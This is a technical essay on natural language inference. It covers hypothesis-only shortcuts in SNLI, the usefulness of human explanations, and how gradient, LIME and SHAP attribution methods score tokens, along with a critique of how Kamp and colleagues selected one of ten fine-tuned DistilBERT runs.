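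Shortcuts can also involve both sentences. A model may learn to answer "entailment" whenever the sentences share most of their words, and no single word would reveal this. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, tried tracing such errors to training examples instead of input words. They retrieved the most influential training pair for each HANS pair that a model had wrongly labeled as entailment. With the better methods, the retrieved pairs had a word overlap of about 0.56, compared with 0.40 for randomly chosen ones. The higher overlap is a useful hint about the cause, though many of the methods they tested did little better than chance.

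### Why shortcuts are harder to use for explanations

Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model could also produce explanations without the premise. They trained one network to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone, and another with the same encoder to predict the label. On the first 100 test pairs, they judged 66 labels correct but only 6.83 explanations, counting partial credit. They conclude that explanations are about ten times harder than labels to get right by relying on shortcuts.

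That comparison probably overstates the role of the premise. With only three labels, guessing is right a third of the time, while guessing a whole sentence almost never works. The networks also struggled to write explanations even when given both sentences. A model that predicted a label and then explained it got 80 of the same 100 labels right and correctly explained 34.68% of those 80, or about 28. Without the premise, correct labels fell by about a sixth and correct explanations by about three quarters. This is only a rough estimate because the two models differ in other ways, but the premise seems to matter much more for explanations than for labels.

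### When a faithful explanation should disagree with people

If a model uses a shortcut, a faithful attribution should show it, and will then often differ from the human highlight, as with run A on the stick pair. If the model uses only the hypothesis, the highlighting rules guarantee some difference on every contradiction and entailment pair, because a faithful attribution will miss all the highlighted premise words.

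Low agreement with people can therefore mean either that the attribution method is poor or that a good method has exposed a poor model. A researcher cannot tell which from the highlights alone and needs separate evidence of what the model used.

On neutral pairs, the annotation rule can make a faithful explanation of a hypothesis-only model agree with people better than a faithful explanation of a model that compares the sentences properly, which is the opposite of the expected result. A hypothesis-only model gives its highest scores to hypothesis words, and those are the only words annotators could mark. The words that hint at the label are also often the ones people would give as the reason for it. In one SNLI pair that Gururangan and colleagues print, a woman sells bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock, and the hypothesis adds that she does it "to help provide for her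 family". A model that has learned to answer "neutral" when it sees a purpose clause would rely on those words, and an annotator would probably highlight them too, because the premise gives no motive.

Averaging agreement over all three labels mixes these effects. A change in the average could come from neutral pairs, where using the premise lowers the highest possible agreement, or from entailment and contradiction pairs, where ignoring the premise reduces the number of matches.

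### Shortcuts in later models

More recent classifiers use the same clues in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak fine-tuned BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, on hypotheses alone and reached 72%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small scored 61.6% with hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences. The paper argues that NLI results should be compared with the hypothesis-only score instead of with chance.

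Labels were easier to predict from the hypotheses alone when language models wrote them. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the hypotheses the models wrote. In the GPT-4 version, "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written sentences scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, so the workers and GPT-4 seem to share some habits.

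Hypothesis-only accuracy shows how well a model could do by using clues in the hypothesis, but not whether a model given both sentences relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. Three of the best models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. This suggests that the models relied on the clues, though the hard pairs may include more ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

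*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a more direct test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The test replaced the premises with uninformative ones and kept the original hypotheses and labels. A model that depended on the premise should then do about equally badly on easy and hard pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy differed by 23.3 percentage points between the two groups, and it was worse than chance on the hard pairs, as expected if misleading clues in the hypotheses determined its answers. Uninformative premises are unusual inputs, so the test may exaggerate how much the model relies on the hypothesis when the premise is useful.

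Training can weaken these habits, although the effects so far are modest. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to training pairs that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. This reduced the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, since two models can be right for different reasons. The direct evidence of reliance comes mostly from fairly small fine-tuned models, but attribution studies on e-SNLI usually examine these models too.

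### Which human explanations help a model

Yao and colleagues measured the usefulness of written explanations by whether they improve a model's predictions. They fine-tuned two language models, T5 and BART, on sentence pairs with and without the human explanations. They then combined two differences in accuracy into a score they call Treu:

$$\text{Treu} = (A_{EE} - A_{00}) + (A_{0E} - A_{00})$$

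Here, $A_{EE}$ is the accuracy of a model given explanations in both training and testing, $A_{0E}$ is its accuracy with explanations only in testing, and $A_{00}$ is its accuracy with no explanations. The score can range from −2 to 2. For T5 on e-SNLI, the three accuracies were 0.981, 0.676 and 0.907. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.074 when the model had trained with them and lowered it by 0.231 when it had not, for a total of −0.157. BART's total was similar, at −0.14, but the scores varied widely by label.

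| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.13 | −0.483 | 0.094 |
| BART | 0.015 | −0.227 | −0.271 |

Explanations with a negative score may still contain useful information, as Yao and colleagues note. The score was negative mostly because of models that had never trained with explanations. On neutral pairs, the accuracy of both models fell by more than 40 percentage points when explanations were added to the input. After training with explanations, both models were right about 98% of the time. That gain is hard to interpret, because a model can learn to predict the label from an explanation's wording without using its reasoning.

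Yao and colleagues suspect that negation causes the difference between labels. Annotators tend to explain entailment by saying what the sentences share, as in "Ocean waves implies the beach", and to explain neutral and contradiction with negations or counterexamples. SNLI's shortcuts suggest a more specific version of this idea. A model that has learned to associate "not" and "no" with contradiction might change a correct "neutral" to "contradiction" after reading "Not all advertisements are ad for beer". This would fit T5's results, where only the neutral score is negative. But it doesn't explain BART's results, because BART's accuracy also fell by about 40 points on contradictions, where associating negation with contradiction should have helped. Yao and colleagues leave a proper test of their hypothesis to future work.

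They also advise annotators to describe precisely how the concepts relate and to avoid counterexamples. This may make explanations easier for models to use, but the advice is hard to follow on neutral pairs. The neutral label means that the hypothesis could be false even if the premise is true, and the most direct way to show this is to describe a case where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, such as an advertisement for something other than beer.

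## How six attribution methods score words

Kamp and colleagues (2023) compared six attribution methods on e-SNLI. Four score each token by calculating how sensitive the model's output is to it: Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient and Integrated Gradient × Input. The other two, LIME and Partition SHAP, hide tokens and score them by how the output changes.

All six methods ran in ferret, a Python library for comparing explanation methods. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model rated positive with a probability of 0.92. The table shows how four of the words scored for "positive".

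| Method | Great | movie | great | nap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradient | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| LIME | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.17 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Partition SHAP scores both uses of "great" as supporting the prediction, while LIME scores both as opposing it. Some of this variation comes from technical settings. Kamp and colleagues do not report their baselines or sample sizes, so the details below come from ferret's later development code, which may differ from the version they used (0.4.1).

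### Scores from gradients

DistilBERT turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Let $x_{jk}$ be the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $j$, and $f(x)$ the model's output for the label in question. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_{jk}$ is the rate at which the output changes when that one number changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce all the gradients for an input. The stick pair has 22 tokens, so it has 16,896 gradients.

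Vanilla Gradient adds up the sizes of a token's gradients and ignores their signs:

$$a_j = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}} \right|$$

A high score means that a small change to the token's embedding could change the output a lot. The score is never negative, as in the first row of the table, so it cannot show whether a token counts for or against the label.

Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to, and keeps the signs:

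$$a_j = \sum_k x_{jk}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}}$$

The method was originally meant to sharpen attribution maps, according to deel-ai's software documentation page *Gradient ⊙ Input*. If the model were linear, the score would be exactly what the token adds to the output. For a neural network, the score is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes. If a model already predicts "contradiction" with high confidence, a slight change in "stick" may barely affect the output, even if removing the word would change the prediction.

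Integrated Gradient deals with this by starting from a baseline input $x'$ that is supposed to contain no information. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and averages the gradients along the way:

$$a_j = \sum_k (x_{jk} - x'_{jk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{jk}}\, d\alpha$$

Captum, the library that ferret uses for its gradient methods, approximates the integral by calculating gradients at a limited number of points. The usage example for Alibi, another library, uses 50 steps, which would take about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

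The names are confusing here. The formula above is the standard definition of Integrated Gradients, but ferret calls it Integrated Gradient × Input. What Kamp and colleagues call Integrated Gradient leaves out the factor $(x_{jk} - x'_{jk})$ and only averages the gradients. This matters because the standard version has a property called completeness, which the shorter version lacks. As Alibi's documentation states it, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline:

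$$\sum_j a_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores therefore depend on the baseline. To build it, ferret keeps the marker at the start and the separator at the end, and replaces everything between them with padding, including the separator between premise and hypothesis. Padding normally extends short inputs so that all inputs in a batch have the same length, and the model ignores it. In the baseline, however, ferret makes the model process padding like ordinary text.

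A model may not treat the baseline as neutral. In the film example, Integrated Gradient × Input gave every token a negative score for "positive". If the approximation was accurate, completeness implies that the model's output for "positive" was even higher on the baseline than on the sentence. The negative scores would then reflect the baseline as much as the words.

### Scores from hidden tokens

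LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a linear formula. For each sample, ferret replaces a random set of tokens with a mask token, which stood for hidden words when DistilBERT was pretrained, and records the probability of the chosen label. Let $z_j$ be 1 if token $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, LIME then finds the scores $a_j$ that minimise

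$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - a_0 - \sum_j a_j z_j \Big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for samples that keep more of the input. With LIME's default settings for text, a sample that keeps half the tokens has a weight of about 0.5, and one that keeps only 1 of 22 tokens has a weight of about 0.007.

Ferret sets the number of samples to the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000. For the stick pair, this gives 484 samples out of about 4.2 million possible combinations, so another random draw can produce different scores. LIME may also hide the separator, and in those samples nothing marks where the premise ends and the hypothesis begins.

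SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are tokens and the payoff $v(S)$ is the label's probability when only the tokens in set $S$ are visible. A token's score is the average amount it adds, over all the orders in which the $n$ tokens could appear:

$$a_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

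An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set, all 4.2 million of them for the stick pair. Partition SHAP avoids this by arranging the tokens in a tree of groups. Suppose the first branch separates the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$. The premise's share is then the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the hypothesis:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P \cup H) - v(H)\big]$$

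The method divides each share among smaller groups in the same way until it reaches single tokens, and the resulting scores are called Owen values. According to the documentation of SHAP, the library that ferret uses for this method, the running time of an exact calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, instead of exponentially. The method is faster because it tests fewer combinations, so the scores depend partly on how the tree groups the words.

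Atanasova and colleagues measured how much computation several methods needed on e-SNLI with BERT. LIME needed about 4 times as much as a plain gradient, and Shapley Value Sampling, which approximates Shapley values by adding words in random orders, needed about 330 times as much. The LIME figure is probably this low because they used few samples. With ferret's settings, LIME would need nearly 4.8 million forward passes to explain 9,824 test pairs, each as long as the stick pair.

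### From 768 numbers to one score

LIME and Partition SHAP score whole tokens, but gradient methods produce 768 numbers per token, and researchers combine them in different ways. In the notation of Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, $u_{jk}$ is the number for dimension $k$ of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The two usual choices are the mean and the L2 norm:

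$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_k u_{jk} \qquad\qquad \text{L2 norm: } \sqrt{\sum_k u_{jk}^2}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the numbers were (3, −3) for "stick" and (1, 1) for "adult". "Adult" would rank higher by mean (1 versus 0), but "stick" would rank higher by L2 norm (4.24 versus 1.41).

Zaman and Belinkov compared both choices on e-SNLI, using BERT models. They scored each ranking against the human highlights by mean average precision, which is 1 if every highlighted word ranks above every unhighlighted word.

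| Method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.413 | 0.653 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard version | 0.473 | 0.633 |

Atanasova and colleagues found a similar gap for Gradient × Input, with 0.356 for the mean and 0.624 for the L2 norm. Random scores reached 0.297, so the mean was only slightly better than chance. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens.

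Vanilla Gradient does equally well with the mean, so averaging alone cannot be the cause. Zaman and Belinkov point out that this method takes absolute values first, so positive and negative numbers cannot cancel. Their results for Guided Backpropagation support this explanation. That method changes gradients only at units called ReLUs, which BERT does not have, so on BERT it should return ordinary gradients with their signs. If so, the first two rows describe the same gradients, and keeping the signs before averaging lowers the score from 0.653 to 0.413.

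Cancellation probably affected Kamp and colleagues' comparison. ferret adds up the 768 numbers for each token, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does, and its documentation at the time listed other ways of combining them only as planned. Vanilla Gradient was therefore the only one of their four gradient methods without cancellation. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient, the two that agreed least with the other methods, were both exposed to it.

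The L2 norm removes the sign, so a word that counts against contradiction can score as highly as one that counts for it. It also breaks completeness, because the norms no longer add up to the change in output. A researcher who wants to know how much of a contradiction score came from the premise needs the sum instead, even though the L2 norm agrees better with human annotations.

The choice between the mean and the L2 norm has an even larger effect on a test that does not involve highlights. Zaman and Belinkov gave multilingual models the same sentence pairs in English and four other languages, and checked whether matching words received similar scores. For Gradient × Input, the average correlation was 0.06 when using the mean and 0.72 when using the L2 norm. It is therefore hard to call a method faithful or unfaithful without saying how it combines the numbers.

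### Which output the scores explain

Each score also depends on which model output $f$ represents. Kamp and colleagues explain the model's predicted label, while Atanasova and colleagues explain the gold label. The choice matters only when the model is wrong, because explaining the gold label then means explaining a label the model did not predict.

ferret's gradient methods also explain a different quantity from LIME and Partition SHAP. They use the logit, the raw score that the model gives a label before converting the three scores into probabilities, whereas the other two methods use the probability. Suppose the logits are 2 for contradiction and 0 for each of the other labels, which makes the probability of contradiction 0.79. If a word raises the contradiction logit to 4 and the entailment logit to 3, that probability falls to 0.72. The word has a positive effect on the logit and a negative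 effect on the probability, so two accurate methods could give it opposite signs.

Some studies explain the loss, a measure of how well the prediction fits the gold label. Zaman and Belinkov define it as the logarithm of the gold label's probability. The gradient of a logarithm is

$$\frac{\partial \log f}{\partial x_{jk}} = \frac{1}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}},$$

so when the model predicts the gold label, switching from probability to loss multiplies every gradient in the input by the same positive number. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. This fits their e-SNLI results, where the switch changed the scores for Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input by only 0.002. Methods that compare outputs on different inputs have no such guarantee, because $f$ changes from one input to the next. Shapley Value Sampling fell from 0.522 to 0.460, and Integrated Gradients with the L2 norm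 fell from 0.633 to 0.599.

### A relation and a sum with the same scores

All of these settings share a more basic limit, which a model with two inputs is enough to show. Let $p$ be 1 if the premise contains a clue such as "stick" and 0 otherwise, and define $h$ the same way for "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. Run B, the imagined model that compares the two sentences, could have the contradiction score $p \times h$. Another imagined model, run C, treats each word as a separate hint and has the score $(p + h)/2$.

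| Clues present | Run B: $p \times h$ | Run C: $(p + h)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Premise clue only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis clue only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For Integrated Gradient, take the baseline $p = h = 0$. On the straight line to the real input, both clues equal $\alpha$ as it rises from 0 to 1. The gradient of $p \times h$ with respect to $p$ is $h$, which equals $\alpha$, while the gradient of $(p + h)/2$ is always one half. The premise clue therefore scores

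$$\text{run B: } \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{run C: } \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by symmetry so does the hypothesis clue. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline makes no difference, because that distance is 1.

Exact Shapley values give the same answer. In run B, the premise clue adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. In run C, it adds 0.5 either way. Partition SHAP gives the same scores, since with only two tokens there is nothing to group. LIME does too if it weights all four rows of the table equally. Its linear formula fits run C perfectly and misses every row of run B by 0.25, but an attribution profile contains only the scores, not the size of the error.

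Vanilla Gradient gives both clues 1 in run B and 0.5 in run C, so the clues tie in both runs. A model with the score $p + h$ would have the same gradients as run B.

The two runs would behave differently on other pairs. If the hypothesis were "An adult is playing a drum", run B's contradiction score would be 0, while run C's would still be 0.5 because of the stick. The task is about the relation between the sentences, but run C doesn't use any relation between them. High scores in both sentences are therefore evidence that a model used both, but not that it compared them. The methods can still identify run A, which uses only the hypothesis. Its score is $h$, so the premise clue gets 0 and the hypothesis clue gets 1.

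How a tokeniser splits words can also change the result. Suppose "empty-handed" becomes two tokens, and run B's prediction requires both of them and "stick". Exact Shapley values give each of the three tokens a third. If Partition SHAP groups the two pieces of "empty-handed", it gives each piece a quarter and "stick" a half, which makes "stick" the top-1 token even though the model is the same.

### Scores for phrases and pairs of words

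Kamp and colleagues (2024) scored phrases instead of tokens. They used software to divide each input into short phrases, or spans, such as "the ships" and "are unloading", which reduced the average input from 24.4 tokens to 15.3 spans. A method counts as selecting a span if at least one of the method's top-k tokens is in it. In their example, no two methods had the same top-4 tokens, but most had tokens from the same verb phrases.

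Other methods, such as that of Sikdar and colleagues (2021), combine token scores into scores for whole phrases. Kamp and colleagues doubt that this is sensible, because one method may systematically favour nouns and another the adjectives that describe them. Scoring phrases also doesn't solve the problem with runs B and C. It can join "holds" to "a stick", but each phrase lies within one sentence, so it can't link them to "empty-handed" in the other sentence.

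Interaction methods score combinations of words. The simplest score for a pair is the effect of both words together minus their separate effects:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{premise clue}) - f(\text{hypothesis clue}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The score is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for run B and $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$ for run C, so it distinguishes the two models, which the six methods could not do. Kamp and colleagues describe a growing line of research on such interactions and give two examples, among others. Song and colleagues (2023) estimate how combinations of word groups affect a prediction, though only with Integrated Gradient. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) found evidence that attribution methods can faithfully reflect linguistic structure in language models.

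A basic version takes little compute on e-SNLI. The stick pair has 8 words in the premise and 6 in the hypothesis, so there are 48 cross-sentence pairs. Hiding each word separately and then each pair takes 63 forward passes, including one for the full input, compared with 484 for LIME. But this tests each pair in only one context. If "stick" is hidden, "holds" may still be enough to contradict "empty-handed", and the interaction between "stick" and "empty-handed" will look weak. Averaging over many contexts would solve this, but it would take many more forward passes.

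Interaction scores also depend on which output a researcher explains. Consider a model with two labels whose logit for contradiction is $-6 + 4p + 4h$. The logit is a sum, so its interaction is 0. The probability of contradiction is 0.002 with neither clue, 0.12 with either one and 0.88 with both, so its interaction is about 0.64. The same model therefore appears to compare the sentences if the researcher explains its probability, but to count separate clues if the researcher explains its logit.

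## Fine-tuning DistilBERT with ten seeds

An attribution profile describes one trained model. To compare six methods, Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with ten different seeds and kept the model whose attribution scores were most like those of the other nine. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) introduced DistilBERT as a smaller and faster substitute for BERT.

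### How DistilBERT learned from BERT

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). DistilBERT's teacher was BERT, which had learned to predict hidden words in English text. Suppose the last word is hidden in "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful day". Ordinary training treats "day" as right and every other word as equally wrong. BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". A student that matches all these probabilities also learns which other words would have made sense.

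If $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $s_i$ is the student's, the student minimises

$$L_{ce} = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i.$$

(The paper prints this without the minus sign.) Sanh and colleagues first flatten both sets of probabilities with a temperature $T$, which divides each raw score $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 2$. A higher temperature therefore gives the less likely words more influence on training.

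The full training objective adds two terms. One is BERT's task of predicting the hidden word, and the other rewards the student when its internal vectors point in the same directions as the teacher's. Sanh and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The score fell by 2.96 points without the imitation term, 1.46 without the vector term and 0.31 without the hidden-word term. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT and starts with a copy of every second one. Starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.69 points, more than removing any single term.

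DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. On an ordinary processor, it completed one GLUE task in 410 seconds, while BERT took 668. Sanh and colleagues describe this as 60% faster, which means it takes 39% less time.

They also removed the signal that BERT adds to each token to show whether it belongs to the first or the second sentence. The separator is therefore the only explicit sign of where the premise ends, and LIME hides it in some of its samples.

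DistilBERT's average GLUE score was 77.0, about 97% of BERT's 79.5, but it fell further behind BERT on two of the inference tasks. It scored 82.2 to BERT's 86.7 on MNLI, a corpus similar to SNLI but with more varied text. On RTE, a small dataset with two labels, it scored 59.9, not far above guessing, while BERT scored 69.3. The gap seems to be smaller on SNLI. DistilBERT reached an F1 score of 0.89 in Kamp and colleagues' 2023 study, and BERT reached 0.894 in their 2025 study with different training settings.

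### Why Kamp and colleagues did not use RoBERTa

Kamp and colleagues give two reasons for preferring DistilBERT to a larger model such as RoBERTa. The first is that computing attributions for RoBERTa takes much longer. Their way of choosing a run added to the computation because it required scores from all six methods for all ten runs. With ferret's later settings, LIME alone would need about 48 million forward passes to explain the test set for ten runs.

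The second reason is that RoBERTa's tokens are harder to match with human highlights. The annotators marked whole words, but the models process pieces of words. DistilBERT's tokeniser splits "unloading" into "un" and "##loading", and a researcher can recover the word by deleting the "##" and joining the pieces. RoBERTa's tokeniser marks the space before a word with a special character, and it can turn an accented letter or a curly quotation mark into a string of unrelated symbols, so the pieces no longer match the original text.

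This second problem can be solved. In 2025, Kamp and colleagues used several models with different tokenisers and aligned the highlights by character. They labelled every character of the original text as highlighted or not, removed the symbols the tokenisers had added, and then transferred the labels from characters to tokens. DistilBERT needs less computation than BERT, which is a reason to prefer it, but tokenisation is not, because both models split words in the same way.

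### The training recipe

The 2023 paper gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input | Premise, separator, hypothesis |
| Training pairs | 549,361, after removing six without a hypothesis |
| Training length | Up to 15 epochs, with early stopping |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weight decay | 0.01 |
| Warm-up | 6% of training steps |
| Seeds | 10 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. With 32 pairs in each batch, the model's weights change 17,168 times per epoch, or at most 257,520 times in 15 epochs. Early stopping ends training sooner if the model stops improving on the development set. The learning rate controls the size of each change, and during warm-up it rises gradually from zero. If the 6% refers to the maximum number of weight changes, warm-up lasts for about nine tenths of the first epoch. Weight decay pulls the weights slightly towards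 zero to limit extreme values.

The learning rate is low. Loncour and colleagues use 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times as high, but train for only one epoch. This difference in training could affect how much the runs differ, so stability measured under one training setup may not carry over to another.

Someone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess the optimiser, the learning rate schedule after warm-up and the early stopping rule. The stopping rule matters most for a study of seeds. If one run stops after 6 epochs and another after 11, their attributions may differ because one model trained longer.

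Kamp and colleagues do not say what their seeds controlled, but they probably set the data order, dropout and the starting weights of any new layers. Hugging Face's standard DistilBERT classifier has two new layers, with about 593,000 weights. The equivalent BERT classifier has only about 2,300 new weights, because it keeps a pretrained layer that DistilBERT lacks. DistilBERT's other 66 million or so weights are the same at the start of every run. The ten seeds therefore capture the randomness of fine-tuning but not of pretraining, which could only add to the differences.

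The chosen run has an F1 score of 0.89 on both the development and test sets. The paper does not report scores for the other nine runs, so readers cannot check whether all ten were equally accurate. Loncour and colleagues address this by keeping only runs whose accuracy does not differ significantly.

### Choosing one run from ten

To choose a run, Kamp and colleagues calculated the Average Pairwise Difference (APD) for each one. They built a table for each run, in which each row is the attribution profile that one of the six methods produces for one input. They added zeros to the end of shorter rows to match the length of the longest input. The rows and columns of all ten tables match.

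The next step compares two runs, $a$ and $b$. Their Average Difference is the mean absolute difference between matching cells. If the tables have $R$ rows and $M$ columns, and $T_a[r,c]$ is the score in row $r$ and column $c$ for run $a$, then

$$\mathrm{AD}(a,b) = \frac{1}{RM}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \big|T_a[r,c] - T_b[r,c]\big|.$$

The APD of a run is its mean difference from the other nine:

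$$\mathrm{APD}(a) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{b \neq a} \mathrm{AD}(a,b)$$

A small example has three runs, X, Y and Z, one method and four words from the stick pair. The scores are invented.

| Run | adult | holds | stick | empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

X and Y differ by 0.1 on "holds" and 0.1 on "empty-handed", for a total of 0.2. Dividing by the four cells gives an AD of 0.05. The AD is 0.20 between X and Z, and 0.25 between Y and Z. Each run's APD is the average of its two ADs, so X has 0.125, Y has 0.15 and Z has 0.225. X has the lowest APD, so it would be the chosen run.

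Z is the least typical because nearly all of its score is on "empty-handed", much like run A, the imagined model that ignores the premise. But APD does not penalise shortcuts, so if X and Y had relied on "empty-handed" and only Z had compared the two sentences, Z would still have been the outlier.

Kamp and colleagues report these values for their ten runs:

| Run | APD | Run | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
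| 1 | 0.00613 | 6 | 0.00628 |
| 2 | 0.00620 | 7 | 0.00614 |
| 3 | 0.00611 | 8 | **0.00595** |
| 4 | 0.00599 | 9 | 0.00604 |
| 5 | 0.00606 | 10 | 0.00621 |

They chose run 8 and call it the "median model". This can mislead, because the median of these ten values lies between runs 3 and 1, while run 8 has the lowest value of all. Run 8 is the run closest on average to the others, which statisticians call a medoid. (Sanh and colleagues use the word in its ordinary sense when they report the median GLUE score of five seeds.)

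### How large a difference of 0.006 is

A difference of 0.006 looks tiny because most of the cells in these tables are padding. Two runs always agree on a padded cell, since both have a zero there. If the longest input in the example had eight tokens, each row would have four extra zeros and every APD would be halved, although the runs would be no more alike. The runs would stay in the same order, because padding shrinks every run's value by the same factor.

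The real factor is probably between three and five. Kamp and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an average length of 21 tokens and a maximum of 113, while their 2024 paper gives 24.4 and 73. The average difference per real token would then be about 0.02 or 0.03.

The meaning of that figure also depends on the size of the scores. According to its current documentation, ferret by default divides the scores in each profile by the sum of their absolute values, so that different methods are comparable. Kamp and colleagues used an earlier version and do not say whether they kept this default. If they scaled the scores this way, the absolute scores in each profile add up to 1, and two profiles can differ by at most 2 in total. Multiplying the average APD of 0.0061 by the number of columns then gives a total difference of about 0.45 with 73 columns, or 0.69 with 113. In the invented example, the total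 difference was 0.2 between X and Y and 0.8 between X and Z.

If every token's score were a random number between 0 and 1 before normalisation, two unrelated profiles would differ by about 0.67. Real profiles tend to have a few high scores and many low ones, so the figure for unrelated profiles would probably be higher. On these assumptions, the ten runs have something in common but are far from interchangeable. Kamp and colleagues could have measured how much unrelated profiles differ on their data by shuffling the scores within each profile and recalculating APD.

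### What else affects APD

Without normalisation, methods with larger scores would dominate the choice of run. For example, if one method's scores are usually around 1 and another's around 0.01, two runs could rank the words in opposite orders under the second method and APD would hardly change.

Even the default normalisation may not fully remove this problem. Attanasio and colleagues report scores for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", and the absolute scores sum to 1.00 for Integrated Gradient × Input but only 0.35 for Integrated Gradient. The missing share probably belongs to the markers at the start and end of the input, which their table leaves out. If Kamp and colleagues also dropped these markers after normalising, some methods would have counted much more than others.

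APD also depends on the size of the scores, whereas the later comparison of methods depends on their order. Suppose one run gives three words scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A second run gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which keeps the order, and a third gives them 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26, which swaps the last two. The third run is closer to the first by APD, with a total difference of 0.12 compared with 0.20 for the second, even though only the second has the same top two words as the first. A researcher who plans to compare top-k words could instead choose the run whose top-k words overlap most with those of the other runs.

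Two runs sometimes predict different labels for the same pair. Kamp and colleagues explain the predicted label, so one run's profile might be for "neutral" and the other's for "contradiction". Loncour and colleagues leave such pairs out, but Kamp and colleagues do not mention doing so. Those pairs could account for part of the APD, and a run with unusual predictions could look like one with unusual explanations.

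LIME's random sampling also adds some noise, even for the same run. Over thousands of inputs, this noise should raise every run's APD by about the same amount and make the ten values look more alike. Running LIME twice on one model would show how much of the 0.006 comes from the sampling.

### Ten nearly equal values

The ten values range from 0.00595 to 0.00628, a spread of about 5% of their mean. Run 8 is 2.6% closer to the others than the average run is, and less than 1% closer than run 4. By this measure, choosing run 8 was only slightly better than choosing at random.

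The narrow range shows only that the runs' average distances are similar, which could be true even if all the runs were far apart or if there were two different kinds of run. For example, five runs might compare the sentences and five take a shortcut, with an AD of 0.003 between runs of the same kind and 0.0086 between runs of different kinds. Each run would then have four others at 0.003 and five at 0.0086, so every APD would be 0.0061. Any run chosen would represent only half of the runs. The ten published averages cannot rule this out, but the 45 separate differences behind them could.

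A chosen run can even resemble none of the others. If one run gives two words 0.9 and 0.1, a second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and a third gives them 0.5 each, the third has the lowest APD because it lies between the other two, which each rely mainly on one word.

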